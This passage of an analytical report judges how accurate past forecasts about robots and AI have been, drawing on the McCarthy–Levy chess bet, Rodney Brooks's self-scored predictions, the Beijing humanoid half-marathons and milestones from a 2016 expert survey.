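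Mullins tried to make such judgements consistent by using a dictionary of vague terms. "Soon" meant one to five years, "several" meant four to ten and "significant" meant more than 15%. With these definitions, two analysts will treat the same word in the same way, but they may still misunderstand what the forecaster meant. Even with the dictionary, 41% of the checked forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation.

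Many forecasts also drop out because nobody can find the facts. In the 2018 study, the team could check only 57% of the 761 forecasts that seemed clear enough to judge, for reasons that included lack of information and lack of time. If forecasts about well-documented subjects such as population are easier both to check and to make, the measured success rate will overstate the accuracy of forecasts in general.

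The lack of stated probabilities is a more serious problem because it makes calibration impossible to check. Kott and Perconti removed the qualifications from their sources' forecasts, so a claim that a technology might be possible given enough progress became a claim that it would be available by 2020. They give O'Hanlon's long discussion of his uncertainty as one reason not to rank the forecasters.

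Mullins's rules had a similar effect. They counted any forecast with a probability of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen, and any with 40% or less as a prediction that it would not. The invented forecaster from the beginning of this report, who gives robots a 38% chance of winning by 2050, would therefore get the same mark as someone who thinks a robot victory is impossible.

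None of these studies has a good baseline, and some of the military predictions look easy in hindsight, such as O'Hanlon's that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. To judge how much skill this took, one would need to know what other informed people expected in the 1990s, or what simply extending the trends of that time would have predicted, but nobody collected those forecasts then.

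The military list also contains both sides of some disputes. O'Hanlon predicted that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while Peters described one on an aircraft. At most one of them could be right, and one probably was, so the pair would add about one success out of two even if nobody in the 1990s had known anything about such guns.

Kott and Perconti summarise a study of forecasts made in 1981 about 18 possible developments in mental health care. The forecasters predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not, and they were right about 13, or 72%. Someone who tossed a coin for each development would have a 5% chance of doing at least as well, so the forecasters probably knew something. But 18 forecasts is a small sample, and coin tossing is a weak baseline because an informed outsider might also have been right about most of the developments.

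Open Philanthropy adds that forecasters often had little reason to try hard. It found no sign that the teams behind even the most prominent long-range studies, or their funders, ever checked how accurate the forecasts were. It also warns against drawing major conclusions from the 2018 study it funded, partly because Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would *first* happen. The study counted one forecast about the labour force in 2000 as a failure because the predicted condition had already been met in 1968, a year after the forecast. That makes sense if the forecast was about a first occurrence, but the forecaster may only have been describing what 2000 would be like.

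### The military forecasts without partial credit

The published counts allow a stricter scoring of the military forecasts. Of the 81 statements, 71 were judged entirely true or entirely false, and the other ten received partial credit. Seven of those ten were judged exactly half true, three about physical technologies and four about information technologies. The counts do not show which group the remaining three belong to, or whether they were more or less than half true, so the strict scores are ranges.

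| Group | Statements | Average score with partial credit | More than half true | Entirely true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technologies | 38 | 0.87 | 84% | 76–84% |
| Physical technologies | 43 | 0.65 | 63% | 56–63% |
| All | 81 | 0.76 | 73% | 69–73% |

The judges gave partial credit so rarely that it hardly affects the overall result. Even with every partial success counted as a failure, more than two-thirds of the statements were true. Partial credit is therefore not the main reason this study's success rate is so much higher than the others. The lenient treatment of early arrivals, the low threshold for calling a technology available and the choice of statements probably matter more.

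The gap between the two groups is less certain. With partial credit, it is 22 percentage points, which Kott and Perconti found statistically significant by both cut-offs they tried. Without partial credit, it could be anywhere from 14 to 28 points. If it is 14, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five.

However, Albright found a similar gap in a different list, written three decades earlier and judged by different people. Forecasters may have made easier predictions about computers in both cases, but luck is an unlikely explanation because the two studies agree. The most dependable finding from all these checks is probably that information technologies have been easier to forecast than physical ones.

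Kott and Perconti recorded whether each technology existed by the deadline but not the year it arrived, so rescoring the forecasts cannot show how well the military forecasters predicted dates. The results support the idea that informed people can often say what engineers will be able to build within 20 or 30 years, but they don't support a forecast that names 2040 instead of 2050.

### Robots need both kinds of technology

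A soccer-playing robot needs information technologies to see the ball and make decisions, and physical technologies such as motors and batteries to move. If forecasts about its body are less reliable than forecasts about its software, a forecast about the whole robot is at most as reliable as the forecasts about its body.

The military scores show how this adds up. Suppose a milestone depends on one physical technology and one information technology, and that forecasts for each come true as often as the averages for their groups. If the two are independent, both forecasts will come true with a probability of

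0.65 × 0.87 ≈ 57%

If a robot depends on three physical technologies and two information technologies, the probability that all five will be ready falls to 0.65³ × 0.87² ≈ 21%. This calculation treats the technologies as independent, which they are not, so the true figure would probably be higher. A forecaster who expects each part of a robot to be ready by 2050 should still be less confident that all of them will be.

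This calculation applies to timelines built from forecasts of the parts. A forecaster who considers the whole robot may already have allowed for the risk that one part is late. The military forecast of a robotic scout was about a complete system, and most judges thought it had come true. But a scout can succeed by driving slowly and sending back pictures, while the robots in the 2050 match would have to beat the best human players in the world.

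The gap between the groups could also close for robots. Albright attributed the success of computer forecasts to a steady, measurable trend, and physical technologies could have one too. RoboCup's roadmap already relies on measurements of running speed, kicking distance and playing time. If the league published those figures every year, forecasters could extend a trend for the robot's body as Kahn and Wiener's generation could for the computer. The trend might still stop, and it would not show when a team could deal with a good cross, but it would make part of the forecast less dependent on opinion.

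## Robot and AI forecasts that have come due

Few of the forecasts in those studies were about machines that compete with people, but other experts made such forecasts, and some have come due. The oldest of these is about chess, which Sammut compared to robot soccer.

### The chess bet of 1968

In August 1968, the AI researcher John McCarthy lost a game of chess to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a party in Edinburgh. Levy recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) that McCarthy replied that within ten years "there'll be a computer program that can beat you". Levy offered to bet £500, more than half his yearly salary, that McCarthy was wrong. Their host, Donald Michie, who ran Edinburgh's department of machine intelligence, took half of the bet.

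More people soon bet against Levy. Seymour Papert, another leading AI researcher, was so confident that he offered to bet on five years instead of ten, but Levy thought this would be unfair to Papert. Around 1974, Michie doubled his share, bringing the total to £1,250. He also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped develop. Michie had become more confident even though Levy had gone undefeated for more than half of the ten years.

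Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978, as the ten years ended, against the program Chess 4.7. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth, he tried a risky opening as an experiment and lost. In the fifth, he went back to slow plans that reached further ahead than the program could calculate, and he won the match 3½–1½.

A program had therefore beaten Levy in a game at about the time McCarthy had predicted. Nobody had written down the terms of the bet, and "can beat you" could have meant winning one game. But McCarthy paid, so he evidently accepted that it meant winning a match. Levy won another match in 1984, against the program Cray Blitz, and lost 4–0 to Deep Thought at the end of 1989.

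The choice between a game and a match makes a difference of up to 11 years. On the chess rating scale, a player rated d points below an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Levy thought Chess 4.7 was at least 200 points weaker than he was. A gap of exactly 200 points gives 0.24 points per game, or 1.2 in five games, and the program scored 1.5. A clearly weaker player can win a game now and then but will rarely win a long match. RoboCup's goal, which needs only one win, leaves the same room for luck.

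If the bet was about a match, a program strong enough to beat Levy appeared between the matches of 1984 and 1989, 16 to 21 years after the party, so McCarthy's date was six to 11 years too early. The rule from the Pentagon studies allows an error of 30% of the horizon, which is only three years for a ten-year forecast. Sammut's figure of nearly 30 years, which The Register quoted, fits Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov in 1997, not Levy's defeat. Beating the world champion was a much harder milestone than the one in the bet.

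Levy's own forecasts were better at first. In 1973 he wrote that he would win the bet, and would still win if it ran for another ten years, to 1988. This 15-year forecast was right, though by little more than a year. His longer forecast was too pessimistic. He was tempted to speculate that no program would become an International Master before 2000, and that a computer world champion belonged in science fiction. But Deep Thought won all four games against Levy, an International Master, in 1989, and Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

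According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the best human chess player. A computer did so 13 years later.

McCarthy told Levy that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win. The strongest programs of 1978 instead used brute force, searching huge numbers of positions, so McCarthy had been wrong about the method as well as the date. A roboticist whose forecast assumes one approach to soccer could also be wrong about the date if a different approach succeeds first.

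Levy told this story 37 years after the party, and he was unsure of some details, such as the year of the Deep Thought match. But his earlier account in Levy and Newborn (1982), *The Levy Bet*, agrees on the date, the ten-year period and the £500.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions of 2018

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. They cover self-driving and electric cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He promised to check them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He labeled most of the predictions "no earlier than" a certain year, some "by" a certain year, and a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

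Brooks's latest check, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, is from the second half of 2026 and counts 19 predictions as still open. His tables contain 53 dates, so he has scored 34. He scored seven of those in this check, before their dates had fully passed, because he considered the outcomes certain.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | What had happened, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
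| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | The largest service was in five cities at the end of 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with any pick-up and drop-off point | Not before 2032 | A similar service in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
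| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Not before 2025 | None |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Not achieved |

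In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic overall. In 2018, many readers had considered them very pessimistic.

However, 42 of Brooks's 53 dates are only predictions that something will *not* happen before a certain year. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Anyone who doubted every promise made in 2018 would have done well on these questions. Brooks's record shows that he was right to be sceptical, but it is little evidence that he can predict when a robot will arrive.

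The predictions with both an earliest and a latest year are a better test of that. Brooks expected the next big thing in AI between 2023 and 2027, and it came in 2023. He admits he was lucky with the year and did not foresee that it would be language models. He also expected space companies to start flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week between 2022 and 2026. By mid-2026 one of the two companies had paused its flights for two years and the other was still building new vehicles, so he scored that prediction as too optimistic. His prediction that dexterous robot hands will arrive between 2030 and 2040 will be a more useful test for robotics.

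### The problem of scoring oneself

The result for driverless taxis in a single city is the least certain. In 2018, Brooks said there would be no such service before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He did not count the prediction as wrong, and in the same update he introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something appears to have happened but is not what people had expected.

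Brooks has good reasons for this. Remote workers help stuck cars, and the cars often choose a different pick-up point from the one he wants. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars requested human confirmation at so many dark traffic lights that the workers fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections. But his 2018 prediction specified only a "driverless" service with free choice of stops, and did not mention remote help. A passenger in a car with nobody at the wheel might say the prediction was wrong.

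Brooks excluded services with remote operators where counting them would have made him wrong, but he counted them for the 50-city prediction. This made the event easier to achieve but hardly put his prediction at risk, since Waymo planned to be in ten cities by the end of 2026 and would have had to reach 50 within a year.

Brooks doesn't always score in his own favour. He scored the conversational agent as a failure because chatbots lacked a lasting memory of earlier conversations, though another judge might have accepted a chatbot that stores notes about its users. He also publishes his original wording, so anyone can score the predictions again. An independent judge who fixed the definitions in advance would still be better.

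Brooks's business interests add to the problem, because his current company, Robust AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he often contrasts them with humanoids, which he considers overhyped. In 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of humanoids in real use would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also predicted that walking humanoids would stay too unsafe to be near people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. The second prediction is directly relevant to soccer, but "pathetic" and "too unsafe" leave a lot of room for judgement. A safety test with a stated limit on collision force would be easier to score.

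Brooks has also collected 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives made, mostly around 2017. Eighteen had target dates up to 2025, and by his account none of those has come true yet. All 18 were too optimistic, as one would expect from people selling the technology. But Brooks chose the predictions and judged them by his own strict definition, so another judge might have counted a few as correct. The failures also weren't independent, because the executives all faced the same difficulty of making cars handle rare situations.

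### Running robots in Beijing

In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 28 researchers forecast when a two-legged robot would beat "the fastest human runners" in a 5 km race through city streets. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by early 2028. Two half-marathons for humanoid robots in Beijing now allow an early check of that forecast.

The first race, in April 2025, suggested that the researchers had been much too optimistic. Only six of the 21 robots finished. The winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, which many amateur runners could beat. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that operators had to guide the robots throughout the race.

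A year later, on 19 April 2026, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor won without remote control in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Nation Thailand's *China’s humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* (2026) reports that several robots finished more than ten minutes ahead of that day's human winners.

| Half-marathon | Time | Average speed |
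|---|---|---|
| Fastest robot, 2025 | 2:40:42 | 2.2 m/s |
| Human world record, March 2026 | 57:20 | 6.1 m/s |
| Winning robot, April 2026 | 50:26 | 7.0 m/s |
| Fastest remote-controlled robot, April 2026 | 48:19 | 7.3 m/s |

At 7.0 m/s, a robot would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes. The best human times are at least about half a minute slower. If the robot can keep up that speed for 21 km, it should also manage it for 5 km.

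The fastest robot did not win, because the rules penalised remote control. According to Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised the fastest robot's time from 48:19 to about 57:59. indy100's *China's humanoid robot smashes half marathon world record* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots ran autonomously, including the first three in the final ranking. The survey's description of the race did not mention autonomy, but the winner steered itself, so the forecast's outcome is the same whether or not autonomy was required.

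Human help is a more serious problem, because a human runner who was picked up after a fall might be disqualified. BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* (2026) reports that teams could pick up robots that fell, and that one called Lightning needed this help after a collision near the finish. Honor entered several robots of the same type, and news reports call more than one of them Lightning, so it isn't clear whether this was the winner.

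The survey's exact condition has therefore not been met. The robots ran a different distance, the fastest human runners were absent, and the German broadcaster DW shows the human runners behind a barrier. But the survey asked when the task would become *feasible*, and a robot that can run four times the distance at faster than record pace has probably shown that it is, unless it had to be picked up. If so, robots reached the milestone just under ten years after the survey, and the forecast was nearly two years too late. That error is well within 30% of the horizon, so the forecast would have counted as a success by the standard used in the Pentagon studies.

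Someone who checked the same forecast after the 2025 race would probably have expected it to fail in the other direction. The robots still had to become almost three times as fast within three years to match the human record, but one year of progress changed the verdict. Brooks scored his predictions about parcel delivery and care for the elderly 18 months early, partly because he had seen no real progress in eight of the ten years. The running robots show why scoring early is risky, although a robot for either task also needs good hands, which a runner does not.

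Robots have become fast over short distances too. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a Tiangong Ultra robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 (Global Times, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final*, 2026). A Tiangong Ultra also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, averaging about 10.5 m/s. Robots built for running can now outrun any soccer player in a straight line, which the robots in Incheon could not do.

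These machines come close to what RoboCup allows. The half-marathon winner's legs are about 95 cm long and its reported height is about 165 cm, so its legs make up about 58% of its height, within the 35% to 70% range in RoboCup's 2026 rules. But a collision on the pitch at 7 m/s would be even more dangerous than the 4 m/s collision Rossi and colleagues calculated.

### Folding, building and thinking

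The 50% dates for the other two physical tasks in the 2016 survey have also passed. They were early 2022 for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, and late 2024 for assembling any LEGO set.

Researchers in the October 2023 survey still placed both tasks in the future. If they were right that no laboratory could yet do either one, the laundry forecast, made 5.6 years ahead, was at least a year and a half too early. The LEGO forecast was not due for about another year, so the survey cannot show whether it failed.

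A robot that folds one kind of shirt in a video would not meet the laundry condition, because shop employees fold many kinds of clothes quickly. To settle the question, someone would have to time a robot and several employees folding the same mixed pile. Similarly, a robot that builds one LEGO model after long practice has not shown that it can build any set it is given.

Brooks offers some evidence that hands are the main difficulty. He writes that robots with suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, while progress on jointed hands has been very slow and machine learning has not sped it up. But he mainly describes hands in wide use, and the survey asked what a leading laboratory could do, so a robot could meet its condition years before a shop could buy one.

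The same survey included many tasks that don't require a body, and the forecast dates for these were more often too late. Some of the outcomes below don't exactly match the survey's conditions.

| Task in the 2016 survey | 50% date | What happened | Was the exact condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | About the start of 2020 | A program had beaten top players by early 2017 | Not shown, because the World Series is a tournament with many players |
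| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | About the start of 2026 | Chatbots could write such essays by 2023 | Probably, though it depends on the teacher and the detector |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest | Early 2050 | AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | Not by this result, because the Olympiad is a different contest |

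The forecast of 2050 for the Putnam competition now looks far too late. The Olympiad is for school students, but both contests consist of hard problems with known solutions.

Researchers also seem to have misjudged the order of these tasks. They put folding laundry 28 years before the Putnam competition. If the Olympiad result is a fair substitute for the Putnam, and no robot could meet the laundry condition in October 2023, then laundry folding came at most 21 months before contest mathematics, and may have come after it. The researchers may have thought that tasks that are easy for people would be easy for machines.

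Exact conditions can also make software tasks harder than they sound. Survey respondents gave a 50% chance that by about mid-2024 AI would be able to write short Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. Grace and colleagues specified that the system would receive only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists during sorting. Any recent chatbot can write quicksort, but its success does not meet this condition because its training data contains many copies of the finished program. The Go task similarly required a machine to beat the best players after training on no more games than those players had played. Grace and colleagues estimated that Lee Sedol, a top professional, had played 50,000 games, and that the program AlphaGo had played 100 million against itself.

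### Short-range forecasts that were too slow

AI forecasts can also be far off over only a few years. The poker forecast gave a date less than four years away, which was probably too late by most of that period. Participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risk gave low chances to the Olympiad result, which was less than three years away. Their forecasts correspond to Brier scores of 0.95 for superforecasters and 0.84 for experts, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

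One bad score does not show that these forecasters were bad at judging AI in general. If 20 breakthroughs each had a 5% chance, at least one would probably happen, and a forecaster who gave 5% to all 20 would score badly on that one but could still be perfectly calibrated. The Olympiad result would be stronger evidence of a general error if the forecasters had also expected progress to be too slow on most other AI questions. Checking this requires a list of questions fixed in advance.

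Sarma and colleagues write that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too well for the test to separate them. Benchmark designers usually want their tests to last, so this suggests that even specialists tend to underestimate progress on such tests. But a benchmark can also saturate because its questions leaked into the training data, in which case the scores exaggerate what the systems can do.

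Forecasts of general AI have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates for some general AI milestones on sites such as Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five, even for milestones that include a robotics requirement. Forecasters who changed their estimates this much must now think their earlier dates were much too late, but neither set of dates has arrived, so nobody can yet say which estimates were better. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to measure calibration.

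### Whether software and robots err in opposite directions

These cases suggest that experts tend to predict software will arrive later than it does and machines that move will arrive earlier than they do. Each group of related forecasts should count as one case, which leaves six cases. The executives who misjudged self-driving cars all made much the same mistake, and the essay and mathematics results both came from progress in language models.

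| Case | Type of machine | Direction of the error | Fits the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1968 bet on a chess match | Software | Too early | No |
| Poker | Software | Probably too late | Yes |
| Essays and contest mathematics | Software | Too late | Yes |
| Executives on self-driving cars | Moving | Too early | Yes |
| Folding laundry | Moving | Too early | Yes |
| Running against the fastest people | Moving | Too late, if the half-marathon counts | No |

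Four of the six fit. If a coin toss decided the direction of each error, at least four would fit 34% of the time, so this is hardly evidence of a pattern. The result also depends on debatable judgements. For example, if Waymo's taxis count as driverless, Brooks was too pessimistic about them, and forecasts about self-driving cars erred in both directions.

The surroundings may matter more than whether the machine has a body. The half-marathon robots repeated one movement along a planned course, whereas a robot that folds laundry must handle cloth that lies differently each time, and a self-driving car must respond to other drivers. Brooks makes a similar distinction when he dismisses videos of dancing and somersaulting humanoids as "theater". He argues that their makers have trained them for exactly the floor and walls in the video, while even a three-year-old can walk through an unfamiliar,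 cluttered house. The chess bet does not fit this explanation, however, because a chessboard is highly predictable and McCarthy's forecast was still too early.

The distinction would also be more convincing if someone had proposed it before the results were known, because with so few cases it is easy to find a rule afterwards that fits most of them. The cases are not a random sample either. Levy's bet is famous partly because so many leading researchers lost it, and Brooks collected the executives' predictions to show how exaggerated the promises had been. A survey is less selective because the researchers choose the tasks before anyone knows the outcomes, but only three of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey needed a robot body.
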